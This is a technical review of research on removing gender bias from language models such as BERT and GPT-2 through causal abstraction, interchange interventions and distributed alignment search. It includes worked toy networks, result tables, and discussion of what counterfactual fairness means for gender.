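Nobody can test every pair of sentences, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested replacements for which the model's output matches the graph's prediction. In the example, aligning G with a₂ gives an accuracy of 100 percent. Aligning it with a₃ would still give 50 percent if half the pairs had subjects of the same gender, because the replacement changes nothing in those pairs and the prediction is trivially right. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which pairs were tested.

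Real sentiment models don't have a formula for Y, so Zur uses the network's own scores. If "She feels happy" receives the gender activations from "He feels happy", the graph predicts the score the network normally gives "He feels happy". Counterfactual pairs thus supply the correct answers for the test. If the sentences in a pair also differ in tone or formality, the test will count those differences as gender.

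Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes the graph in such an analysis as probably only a partial account of how a task works or should work. The graph in Zur's thesis shows how the task should not work. Zur looks for a biased structure in the model to find the arrow to remove.

### From a correct graph to a fair model

Once researchers have an alignment, they can put the same vector in the gender activations for every input, which is a fixed intervention. Zur claims that if the graph is a causal abstraction of the network, the altered network is counterfactually fair. The reason given is that the input's gender no longer determines the activations aligned with G. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

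1. Suppose the graph correctly predicts every interchange intervention on G.
2. Take any real sentence s, record its gender activations, and use them for every input.
3. For an input b, the altered network now gives the output of an interchange intervention with b as the base and s as the source. By step 1, this is the graph's output with S from b and G from s.
4. "She feels happy" and "He feels happy" have the same S, and both now take G from s, so the altered network gives them the same output.

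In the small network, fixing a₂ at 2, its value for "He is delighted", gives every sentence a score of its joy plus 2, whatever the subject's gender. The outputs for a pair are then identical, which satisfies even the stricter version of counterfactual fairness. If the network outputs probabilities for the next word, those probabilities are identical, so the words drawn from them have the same distribution.

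This argument is valid, but step 3 requires the graph to be correct even when the base and source are unrelated sentences. Researchers will often test the graph on counterfactual pairs, because those come with correct answers. A graph could pass every test in which "She feels happy" takes its gender value from "He feels happy" and still fail when the value comes from "The man was furious". So tests on matched pairs alone don't justify using one vector for all inputs.

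The argument also weakens gradually if the graph is only mostly right. Suppose 100 test sentences form 50 counterfactual pairs, and the graph with the chosen source predicts the exact output for 95 of the sentences. A pair can have unequal outputs only if at least one of its sentences is among the 5 failures, so at most 5 of the 50 pairs are unequal. This limits how many pairs the model treats unfairly, but not how large the differences are, and it doesn't extend to sentences outside the test.

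### Why an arbitrary vector may not work

Zur goes further and claims that any fixed vector will work. The thesis illustrates this with a fact-checking model that accepts any statement that is true or sounds confident, so it accepts "The sky is surely red!" Twelve activations encode confidence, and Zur replaces them with the numbers 1 to 12 for every input. Zur argues that these numbers need not stand for any level of confidence, because they are the same for every input.

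Causal abstraction doesn't support this claim, because the condition covers only activations that real inputs produce. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that Zur co-wrote, leaves the alignment undefined for activation values that no input produces. These values correspond to no value of G, so the graph yields no prediction about them.

In the small network, the graph correctly predicts the result of every interchange intervention on a₂, but setting a₂ to zero does not change the size of the bias.

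| Value of a₂ | Score, female subject | Score, male subject | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fixed | joy + 1 | joy + 2 | 1 |
| Fixed at 1 (female) | joy + 1 | joy + 1 | 0 |
| Fixed at 2 (male) | joy + 2 | joy + 2 | 0 |
| Fixed at 1.5 (average) | joy + 1.5 | joy + 1.5 | 0 |
| Fixed at 0 | joy | joy + 1 | 1 |

The third activation, a₃, holds a second copy of the gender, which has no effect as long as a₂ is at least 1. Setting a₂ to zero makes the term max(0, a₃ − a₂) equal 1 for male subjects. No real sentence produces the average value of a₂ either, but using it happens to be harmless in this network. Zur tries both zeros and averages, which are common choices.

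Any vector would work if the two sentences in a counterfactual pair produced identical activations everywhere outside Π(G). But causal abstraction allows the other activations to differ, as long as the difference has no effect when Π(G) holds a value from a real input. Researchers can still test an arbitrary vector by running the altered model on counterfactual pairs, but the evidence for fairness then comes from that test rather than from the theory.

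Geiger and colleagues use a different graph to analyse experiments that zero activations. It has a node for whether someone has erased the concept instead of a node for the concept itself. They note that such experiments can show whether a model uses a concept but not how.

The problem also occurs in real networks. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. Some of these shifts are harmless because the later computation ignores them. Others are harmful because they activate normally dormant pathways, as in the small network. Grant and colleagues adapt a training penalty that keeps the altered activations closer to natural ones, which makes harmful shifts less likely.

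Researchers can also measure how far an edit moves the activations, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does for Gemma 3, a Google model. The cosine similarity between edited and original activations, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, stayed above 0.99, and their lengths differed by about 10 percent at most. Edits at a neighbouring position moved the activations about as far but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the results.

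For a gender edit, though, similarity of the whole vector is a weak check. If gender accounts for 1 percent of a vector's squared length, setting that part to zero still leaves a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the original, even though the gender activations could be far outside their natural range.

### Other routes from gender to the output

Substituting a vector from a real sentence still leaves some bias if the network also uses gender information stored elsewhere. For example, if the small network's formula were a₁ + a₂ + 0.5a₃, fixing a₂ would leave a gap of half a point. An exact interchange test would reveal the gap, because "She is upset" with a₂ from a male sentence would score 3, while "He is upset" scores 3.5. A test that accepted any score within one point as a match would miss it. Large language models have many places to store a second copy of gender information, since they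 compute separate activations for every word at every layer.

The text may also signal gender in several ways. *Converting Representational Counterfactuals to Natural Language*, a 2024 paper, edits the gender in a model's internal representation of a biography and turns the result back into text. The male versions tended to include more words associated with professions, which suggests that the model connects gender with more than pronouns. An alignment that captures only pronouns will miss these associations, but one that captures them all may also remove information about people's jobs, which an employer could legitimately use.

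### Fairness leaves the output open

Two fixed vectors can both make a model counterfactually fair but give very different results. If the fact-checker treats every statement as unconfident, it accepts exactly the true ones. If it treats them all as confident, it accepts everything, including false statements such as "the sky is red". Both versions are fair because they ignore how confident a statement sounds, but the second is useless as a fact-checker. Because fairness doesn't determine the right output, Zur looks for a vector that also preserves the model's original abilities.

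### Whether gender can be a separate cause

All of this assumes that gender can be its own node, separate from the things it influences. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that it can't. Their main example is graduate admissions in the 1970s at the University of California, Berkeley, which accepted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants. The gap disappeared within departments. It arose because women applied more often to the competitive ones. The usual causal graph has arrows from sex to choice of department, from department to admission, and from sex directly to admission. To find the direct effect, an analyst changes the applicant's sex and holds the department fixed.

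This requires modularity, the assumption that each arrow is a separate mechanism that one could change without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject that assumption for sex. They argue that the tendency of men rather than women to study mathematics is part of what being a man or a woman means in our society, not a separate effect of sex. If the tendency disappeared, the category itself would have changed, and so might its other effects.

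Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare gender to religion. Going to Sunday Mass is part of what Catholicism is, rather than a cause or simply an effect of being Catholic. A modular graph implies that if all Catholics went to a Saturday Shabbat service instead, the "Catholic" node would keep its meaning and its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an individual Catholic can skip Mass, but they claim that the category gets its meaning from practices like these.

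They also argue that the direct effect is not what makes discrimination wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is being irrational and unkind, but this isn't discrimination in the sense that concerns the law, because earlobes have no social significance. Sex does have social significance, which they think comes from the patterns that the graph treats as separate effects. They propose diagrams of what makes up a category, which people could use to debate which ways of acting on that category are wrong.

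Kasirzadeh and Smart raise a further difficulty in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*. They consider the claim that a woman called Nora would have got a loan if she had not been Latina. To judge whether this is true, one has to decide which imaginary versions of Nora are similar enough to the real one, and different choices can give contradictory answers. They slightly misdescribe the definition by Kusner and colleagues, saying that it keeps everything about the person the same except the protected attribute. It keeps only the background factors the same, which is why the woman in the hiring example gains two years of experience as a man. But their objection still applies, because somebody has to decide what counts as background.

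### A narrower meaning for the node

Zur accepts that a single variable may not be able to capture what gender means. Gender and society shape each other, but the causal graphs used here can't contain loops. The thesis therefore defines G much more narrowly, as the effect of a gendered phrase on one model, measured on one dataset. The phrase affects the model's output, but the output doesn't affect the gender of the phrase, so there is no loop. Zur expects this argument to weaken if language models become common enough to influence what people understand by gender.

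The objection that nobody can intervene on gender alone doesn't apply to the narrower meaning, because a researcher can replace twelve numbers in a network and leave the others unchanged, whatever gender is in society. The researcher still has to determine which numbers or words represent gender.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar reply about race, that other people's perception of race, rather than race itself, causes worse treatment. In a version of the paper about gender, Mossé and colleagues object that perceived gender raises the same problem, because it is bound up with perceived names, education and so on. For example, a CV that lists Barnard, a women's college, gives information about both education and gender. A researcher who aligns "Barnard" with G will remove its effect on a hiring score, while one who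 treats it as education will keep it, and examining the network can't show which choice is right.

Their own solution uses causal abstraction differently. They put gender in a high-level model and features such as names, pronouns, dress and education in a separate low-level model, with an alignment that records how the features make up gender. Modularity has to hold only within each model, so they don't have to treat a name as independent of gender. They compare this to a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Being crimson is one way of being red, not a cause of it, so the two colours belong in models at different levels, and both models can be correct.

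This works for the bird because every shade of red has the same effect, but gender may not have a single effect. Changing "Anne" to "Andrew" on a CV may affect an employer differently from changing Barnard to Columbia, though both changes make the applicant seem more likely to be a man. If the effects differ, someone has to combine them into one number. Mossé and colleagues point out that an average reflects a value judgement, since it can hide the treatment of especially marginalised women, such as Black women. One alternative is to report the largest effect.

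In a language model, researchers can test whether different gender signals have different effects. They can take gender activations from sentences with "she", "my sister" or "Anne" and check whether the graph predicts the results equally well for each. If it does, a single node summarizes well how the model uses these signals. If the graph fails for names, holding the node fixed will not remove their effect.

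The narrower meaning weakens the protection that counterfactual fairness was supposed to give people. A model could pass Zur's version and still score a woman lower because her gender affected the career she describes. The narrower meaning also gives no reason to protect gendered words over other words, so that reason has to come from the social facts that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe. Zur's argument therefore supports a claim about one model's use of certain words, and calling the result fair to women requires further assumptions about the world.

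### A node with two values

G can only be male or female, because the datasets Zur uses to measure bias contain pairs such as "he" and "she" or "man" and "woman". Zur acknowledges that this leaves out non-binary people and is itself a form of bias.

It also leaves a gap in the fairness argument, because a test on male and female sentences gives no evidence about other sentences. Suppose that in the small network, sentences about a person called "they" set a₃ to 3. Fixing a₂ at 1 gives men and women a score of joy + 1, but gives this person joy + 1 + max(0, 3 − 1), or joy + 3. Accuracy on the test would be perfect, even though the altered model would still treat one group differently.

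A gender node with two values can also be too simple to describe a change from male to female. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the US Supreme Court considered the case of a man fired for being gay. As Mossé and colleagues recount, the majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job, and found sex discrimination, while the dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, who would also have been fired.

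The same choice arises with "He lives with his husband". Changing it to "She lives with her husband" changes the person's gender but also makes the couple a different-sex one. "She lives with her wife" keeps the couple same-sex but changes the partner's gender too. A node with only two values can't record which change the researcher made. Mossé and colleagues describe a version with four values, which separates men and women who conform to gender norms from those who don't. If a model treats conforming and nonconforming men very differently, a single value for "male" will predict its outputs poorly.

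## Removing gender's effect on BERT's sentiment scores

Zur tried fixed interventions on BERT, which Google released in 2018. The experiment is from 2023 and BERT is very small by current standards, but the task is simple enough to follow one removal from start to finish. This copy of BERT was trained further on SemEval 2018, a sentiment benchmark, to score how much joy a text expresses. Its scores correlated at 0.692 with human ratings, which put it among the ten best of more than 200 entries.

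Zur measured gender bias with the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad published in 2018. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved et al., 2021) describes it as 8,640 English sentences built from eleven templates. Each template has one slot for a person and one for a word expressing anger, sadness, fear or joy. Changing only the person gives counterfactual pairs such as "He feels happy" and "She feels happy". The gender node G stands for the gender the sentence signals for its subject, and the task is to find BERT's internal encoding of it.

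BERT gave the male sentence a higher joy score in 90.4 percent of pairs. The average absolute difference between the two scores in a pair was 3.82. Zur doesn't state the scale of the scores, so this figure is mainly useful for comparison with the differences after gender's effect is removed.

### Finding the gender coordinates

A network may represent gender across many activations, each of which also carries other information. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search for such cases. The method rotates the activations, which means it describes the same activations using a new set of axes.

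A fictional network with two activations shows why this helps. Let S be the joy in a sentence, and let G be 0 for a female subject and 1 for a male one:

a₁ = 0.8S − 0.6G

a₂ = 0.6S + 0.8G

score = 0.2a₁ + 1.4a₂

The score is S + G, where S is the sentence's joy and G is 1 for male subjects and 0 for female ones. "She feels happy" has a joy of 5 and activations a₁ = 4 and a₂ = 3. "He feels furious" has a joy of 0 and activations a₁ = −0.6 and a₂ = 0.8. Changing only the gender of the first sentence to match the second should raise its score from 5 to 6. But replacing its a₁ with the second sentence's value gives 4.08, and replacing its a₂ gives 1.92, because each activation mixes joy with gender.

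Rotating the axes gives new coordinates r₁ = 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂ and r₂ = −0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂, which equal S and G exactly. Changing r₂ from 0 to 1 and rotating back gives activations a₁ = 3.4 and a₂ = 3.8. The score is then 6, which matches the prediction from the graph.

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation, so the method learns it:

1. Choose a layer, choose how many rotated coordinates will stand for gender, and start with any rotation.
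2. Run the model on a base sentence and a source sentence, and rotate both sets of activations.
3. Replace the base's gender coordinates with the source's, rotate back, and let the model finish its computation.
4. Compare the output with the graph's prediction, and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the error. Repeat with other sentences.

This training changes only the rotation, not the model's weights. Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. Searching through groups of individual activations gave an interchange intervention accuracy of at most 60 percent for the expected graph, while the best learned rotation gave 100 percent.

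For BERT, Zur reports 87.7 percent accuracy on counterfactual pairs and concludes that BERT computes the subject's gender and uses it for almost all inputs. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many coordinates Zur swapped. Swapping a whole layer would give 100 percent on such pairs, because the computation would continue as it does for the source sentence. The thesis doesn't report how many coordinates were swapped, in which layer, or how close two scores must be to count as a match.

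The coordinates may also hold something more specific than gender. Geiger and colleagues tested another version of BERT, which judges whether one sentence implies another, and found coordinates that seemed to encode whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". They then trained a second rotation within those coordinates that split them almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, which showed that BERT had stored the words rather than the relation between them. Zur's coordinates could also store words such as "he" or "woman", in which case they might miss gender signals that the corpus doesn't contain. Zur didn't test for this.

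### Results of the fixed interventions

Zur then gave the gender coordinates the same values for every sentence, trying four options: zeros, the average values for male sentences, the average values for female sentences, and the midpoint of those two averages. The thesis also describes a learned vector, trained to make each sentence's score match the average of BERT's original scores for the male and female versions. If "He is happy" scored 6 and "She is happy" scored 5, both should now score 5.5. Zur gives no results for the learned vector.

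The table shows the results, along with those of iterative nullspace projection, an older method for removing a concept.

| Model | Male sentence scored higher | Mean gap | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 90.4% | 3.82 | 0.692 |
| Zeros | 66.4% | 0.89 | 0.658 |
| Average male | 68.8% | 0.76 | 0.647 |
| Average female | 83.9% | 1.42 | 0.644 |
| Midpoint | 75.1% | 1.10 | 0.646 |
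| Nullspace projection | 58.5% | 0.82 | 0.280 |

The fixed interventions reduced the mean gap by 63 to 80 percent with little loss of accuracy. When the intervention used zeros, BERT would still have ranked among the top 20 entries on the benchmark. Zur didn't need to retrain BERT or access its original training data.

The mean gap of the model with zeros is still almost a quarter of the original, although Zur calls this model "unbiased". The sentences in a pair differ only in their gender words, and the model doesn't choose words at random, so any difference between their scores is an effect of gender and violates counterfactual fairness. The male sentence also still scored higher in about two thirds of pairs, whereas random differences would favour each gender about equally often.

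A fixed intervention gives every sentence the same gender coordinates, so the remaining effect of gender must reach the score through something other than these coordinates. The size of this effect also depends on the vector used, with the average female vector leaving almost twice the gap of the average male one. If the rest of the network were linear, all four vectors would leave the same gap, because each would shift every score by a constant amount. Zur suggests that the average female vector may resemble the inputs for which the graph's predictions fail.

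This was hard to foresee from the accuracy of 87.7 percent. If the graph had predicted the exact result of a fixed intervention for 87.7 percent of sentences, scores could have differed in at most 24.6 percent of pairs, twice the 12.3 percent share of failures. They differed in at least 66.4 percent. Zur measured the accuracy only within matched pairs, so it doesn't apply to using a single vector for every sentence.

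Zur also used the same corpus to find the coordinates and to measure the remaining bias. The corpus has few templates, so its sentences are very similar, and the results are weak evidence of how well the removal would work on ordinary text.

### Removing whatever predicts gender

Setting the rotated gender coordinates to zero is a projection that removes the activations' components along certain directions. Iterative nullspace projection also does this, but it chooses the directions by repeatedly training a linear classifier to predict gender from the activations and removing the direction the classifier uses. It therefore finds directions that predict gender, whether or not the model uses them, while distributed alignment search finds directions that affect the output.

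In Zur's experiment, nullspace projection came closest to favouring each gender equally often, but it reduced the correlation with human ratings to 0.280. This makes its small gap less impressive, since a model that gave every sentence the same score would have no gap.

Feder and colleagues remove gender by retraining BERT instead. They attach a classifier that learns to predict gender, and adjust BERT's weights in the direction that makes those predictions worse. To protect other information, BERT also continues its original language training and learns to predict a concept that should survive, in this case race. BERT's weights minimise

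error on language tasks + error on race − λ × error on gender

where λ sets how strongly the training removes gender. Afterwards, a new classifier could predict gender only slightly better than chance. Across all their experiments, accuracy on the concepts they wanted to keep fell by 2 to 10 percentage points.

The researchers checked the method on 33,738 longer sentences, using a classifier that identifies each sentence's mood. They measured the true effect of gender as the change in the classifier's mood probabilities when they swapped the gender words and names, and compared it with the change caused by removing gender from BERT. They made this comparison on three versions of the data, in which gender and mood were correlated to different degrees.

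| Correlation of gender and mood | True effect | Change with CausaLM | Change with nullspace projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.331 |
| 0.245 | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |

Nullspace projection changed the predictions two to four times as much as swapping gender did. Feder and colleagues suggest that the projection also removes information about other concepts, which would explain the low correlation in Zur's experiment as well. CausaLM's estimates were much closer to the effect of swapping gender, although they were too high each time.

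A close match doesn't prove that the removal worked, because removing gender can change a score by a different amount than switching it. If a model gives men 6 and women 5, switching gender changes a score by 1, but a perfect removal that gives everyone 5.5 changes it by 0.5. Feder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't switch a concept from one value to another. Counterfactual fairness also requires the male and female versions of a sentence to get the same prediction after the removal, and their comparison doesn't test this.

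Removing gender's effect did improve accuracy when the training data were misleading. Both classifiers were trained on the data with the strongest correlation between gender and mood, then tested on data without that correlation. The ordinary classifier was right 92.4 percent of the time, and the one built on the retrained BERT was right 97.1 percent.

LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) replaces the repeated steps of nullspace projection with a single formula. It makes the smallest change to the activations, on average, that leaves a linear predictor of gender no better than a constant guess. It does this by making the average activations equal for the two genders, but other differences can remain. Suppose an activation a is 0 for every female sentence and either 1 or −1, equally often, for male ones. The averages are already equal, so LEACE would not change a, but a later layer that computes max(0,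 a) would still output 1 for half of the male sentences and 0 for all the rest.

### Does the model normally use these directions?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a learned direction can control a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use it. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three activations:

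(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

Only h₃ carries the signal. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would change the output if it weren't.

An interchange intervention along a direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally replaces the sum h₁ + h₂ with its value for another input and splits the change equally between the two. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the sum rises from 1 to 5, and the activations become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the intervention had replaced h₃. The direction has perfect interchange intervention accuracy, although the network normally relies on h₃ alone.

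Removal along this direction also works, but only by cancelling the signal, which is still in h₃. For an input of 5, setting the sum to zero gives (2.5, −2.5, 5) and an output of −5 + 5 = 0. For an input of 1, it gives (0.5, −0.5, 1) and again an output of 0. The cancellation works only while h₁ matches h₃. If a new kind of input produced (0, 0, 5), the sum would already be zero, so the intervention would change nothing and the output would be 5. Gender removal that relied on such a cancellation could work for the pronouns in a test corpus but fail for names.

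Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. In their test sentences, Mary and John go to a store, and the model should predict that the next word is "Mary", the person John gives something to. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that encodes the order of the two names, in a part of the model that contributes little to this task according to earlier research. Swapping values along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent on average, although swapping all the activations in that part slightly increased the preference. When they kept only the portion of the direction that can affect later computation, the preference fell by just 13.5 percent.

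A direction in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, did much better. It reduced the preference by 140.7 percent, so the model now preferred the wrong name on average. After the same correction, the reduction was 127.5 percent. Makelov and colleagues therefore don't reject the search method. They recommend gathering further evidence about how the model uses a direction, and consider the residual stream less prone to the problem.

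Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a good direction will often include some of that variation. They apply the correction to h₃, the activation that carries the signal in the three-activation network. Swapping h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5 without the correction but only to 1.8 with it, so the test would wrongly reject h₃.

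That figure depends on the length of the vector that describes the direction. The correction shortens this vector, and Wu and colleagues don't restore its length. The formula of Makelov and colleagues requires a vector of length one, and with that length the output reaches the full 5. But the misleading direction then passes the test too, because the correction turns both directions into the same one. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't identify the correct direction in this network, though not for the reason they give. GPT-2 has many more dimensions, so the test can be more informative there.

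Wu and colleagues also point out that swapping along the disputed GPT-2 direction changed the model's prediction in at most 4.2 percent of cases. They consider this a failure to find anything, because the model normally gets 91.6 percent of these sentences right and they often reach much higher accuracy in their own studies. Makelov and colleagues defend measuring the change in preference, because several parts of a model often contribute to one prediction and three shifts of this size would reverse it. Their measure is more relevant to joy scores, because even a small shift changes the score. Removing only part of gender's effect still leaves men and women with different scores.

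### How much a successful alignment proves

The search can also succeed because it has so many possible alignments to choose from. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network aligns perfectly with any algorithm if researchers replace the rotation with an arbitrarily complex reversible function. In the paper's experiments, language models with random weights reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on the task with Mary and John, which those models can't do, because the function had learned to produce the right answers from activations that contained no solution.

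This proof doesn't apply to Zur's alignment, because a rotation is linear. But even rotations can find patterns in random networks. Geiger and colleagues ran their search on untrained networks that performed at chance on the task with pairs of objects. The search didn't improve accuracy in small networks, but it did once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Zur doesn't report a search on a copy of BERT with random weights, which would show how much of the 87.7 percent comes from the search itself.

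Allowing only rotations also has a drawback. If BERT encodes some gender information non-linearly, a rotation may not be able to separate it from joy, and some bias will remain after the intervention. A more flexible function might capture that information and increase accuracy, but the higher accuracy would be weaker evidence about how BERT works. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. In Pythia, a family of small open models, they found that perfect alignment required less complex functions as training progressed. This suggests that researchers should report an alignment's complexity along with its accuracy.

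We can measure the gaps that remain after Zur's interventions from the scores for each pair alone. These gaps show that the edited BERT isn't counterfactually fair, whether or not Zur found the right coordinates. But if a removal closed every gap in the corpus, we would need to know how it did so, because effects that cancelled there might not cancel in untested sentences.

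## Removing gender's effect on GPT-2's pronouns

Removing gender's effect is harder to define for a model that writes text than for one that scores sentiment, because the text itself can be gendered. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 is much more likely to continue with "she" than with "he", although the prompt doesn't mention the nurse's gender. Here the gender node G is the model's internal encoding of the gender it associates with an occupation, and the undesired effect is the influence of that association on the pronoun.

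### Measuring the effect

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, carried out the first detailed causal study of this effect. In their graph, the prompt affects the pronoun through the model's internal components, and any of these can serve as the intermediate variable. They put 169 occupations into 17 templates, such as "The [occupation] was fired because". For each prompt, they divided the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun by that of the stereotypical one to get the odds. They then replaced the occupation with "man" if its stereotype is female, or "woman" if it is male, and computed the odds again. For the nurse, the calculation is:

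odds of "he" after "The nurse said that" = 3.1% / 22.4% ≈ 0.14

odds of "he" after "The man said that" = 31.5% / 2.4% ≈ 13.1

total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

The average total effect was 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 225 in the largest. It was only 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the association comes from training. These averages are sensitive to small probabilities. If GPT-2 had given "he" a probability of 0.31 percent after "nurse" instead of 3.1 percent, the effect for that prompt would have been about ten times as large.

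The ideal total effect is above zero. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse" would have odds of 1, and if its odds after "man" were still 13.1, its total effect would be 13.1 − 1 = 12.1. A total effect of zero would mean that the odds were the same after both words, either because the model favored "he" after "nurse" too or because it no longer linked "man" with "he".

The measure also ignores pronouns other than "he" and "she". A model could balance those two perfectly and still almost never use "they". In the smallest version of GPT-2, "they" had a probability of between 0.2 and 4.2 percent after "The [occupation] said that".

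### Finding and retraining the responsible parts

To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, Vig and colleagues used an interchange intervention: they ran GPT-2 on "The nurse said that" but set the neuron to the value it has when "man" replaces "nurse". In GPT-2 small, changing the most influential 4 percent of neurons together had as much effect as changing all of them. The neurons' separate effects added up to 4.0, compared with 112.3 when all changed at once, so testing neurons one at a time underestimates their combined influence.

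More than half of those influential neurons were in the first two layers. The first layer holds a vector for each word, so replacing that whole vector is the same as replacing "nurse" with "man". The concentration of influential neurons in these layers therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 stores stereotypes in one small place.

Vig and colleagues used a different kind of prompt to study attention heads, which move information between words. One example is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, while "was screaming" implies that "she" is the farmer. The researchers changed "she" to "he" and measured how the odds of the two continuations changed. Ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, mostly in the middle layers, accounted for as much of the effect as all 144 together. The total effects were much smaller for these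 prompts, at 0.25 for GPT-2 small and 1.05 for the largest version, even though the researchers had left out the prompts with the weakest effects.

Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, asked whether retraining only the heads responsible for gender bias would reduce it. They used three methods to search for these heads in GPT-2 small with the occupation prompts, and five of the top ten heads were the same for all three. Most were in the last layers rather than the middle ones, probably because the prompts were different, so a list of "gender bias heads" depends on the test that produced it.

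They then trained the chosen heads on sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. The table shows how much each bias measure improved over the original model, and how much perplexity rose. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias are collections of sentence pairs in which one sentence fits a stereotype better than the other.

| Part retrained | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Occupation prompts | Rise in perplexity |
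|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten heads chosen by the researchers' new method | 4.8% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 17.5% |
| Ten random heads | −0.2% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 17.0% |
| Whole model | −1.4% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 44.2% |

Choosing the right heads clearly helped on CrowS-Pairs, where random heads made no difference. Even there, the model assigned the more stereotypical sentence a higher probability 55 percent of the time, down from 58 percent. On WinoBias, retraining the whole model worked better. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the tests measure different kinds of bias, which may depend on different parts of the model.

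### Fixing GPT-2's gender coordinates

Zur also tried fixed interventions on GPT-2, using the same search for gender coordinates as for BERT. The best alignment had an interchange intervention accuracy of 76 percent, lower than for BERT.

The search used pairs such as "The doctor said that" and "The nurse said that", which Zur acknowledges are not counterfactual pairs. The counterfactual of a male doctor is a female doctor, not a nurse. Changing "doctor" to "nurse" also changes the person's training, duties and authority, any of which could affect the text that follows. Zur hopes that these differences average out over many pairs, leaving only the difference in stereotyped gender.

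Averaging removes differences specific to one pair, but not differences shared across the whole list. The female-stereotyped occupations in the data include nurse, maid, secretary and teacher, while the male-stereotyped ones include judge, president, surgeon and senator. Coordinates that separate these groups could encode authority as well as gender.

"The actor said that" and "The actress said that" come much closer to a true counterfactual pair. But the pronouns *should* differ here, because "actress" means the person is a woman. Requiring the same output for both would rule out correct English. The aim is therefore to stop the model from inferring gender from an occupation, while letting it use a gender that the text states. This is narrower than removing every effect of gender, and it requires a graph with separate nodes for stereotyped and stated gender, whereas Zur's graph has only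 one gender node.

Zur compared the fixed interventions with ROME, an editing method that changes a model's weights to store a new association, such as one between "doctor" and "she".

| Model | Total effect | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 244.4 | 15.69 |
| ROME | 34.6 | 14.82 |
| Zeros | 8.3 | 14.80 |
| Average male | 8.7 | 14.80 |
| Midpoint | 12.8 | 14.80 |
| Average female | 16.5 | 14.80 |

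The fixed interventions reduced the total effect by 93 to 97 percent, and ROME reduced it by 86 percent. Zur attributes the difference to ROME editing associations for particular occupations, whereas the gender coordinates apply to all occupations, including those not used in the search.

Perplexity improved slightly, which is surprising for an edit that discards information. It was also identical for all four vectors. This suggests that the choice of vector hardly affected the model's predictions on the Wikipedia text used for this test, so the test may be a poor measure of how much the edit harms the model.

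The total effects may also be low partly because the edit removed some of the model's knowledge of gendered words. Across the 17 templates, Vig and colleagues found average odds of 21.9 for "he" over "she" after "man", and 17.2 for "she" over "he" after "woman". A model that kept those odds and was perfectly balanced for every occupation would have a total effect of about 16 to 21. Three of Zur's four results are below that range. Either the edited model now leans towards anti-stereotypical pronouns, or it has partly lost the connection between "man" and "he". The second is likely, since a fixed intervention gives "man" and "nurse" the same gender coordinates. Zur doesn't report the pronoun odds for "man" and "woman" after the edit, which would settle the question.

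### Keeping the gender that words state

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, measure the two kinds of gender separately. Their method, DAMA, edits LLaMA, a family of models from Meta. They use human ratings of how strongly each word is associated with men or women, from −1 (female) to 1 (male). One rating, s, is for stereotype and the other, f, is for the word's definition. "Lifeguard" has s = 0.6 and f = 0, because lifeguards are stereotypically male but can be of any gender. They then fit the equation

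P("he") − P("she") = a·s + c·f + b

where a is the influence of stereotypes, c is the influence of definitions, and b is a general preference for "he". Ideally, an edit would bring a to zero and leave c alone.

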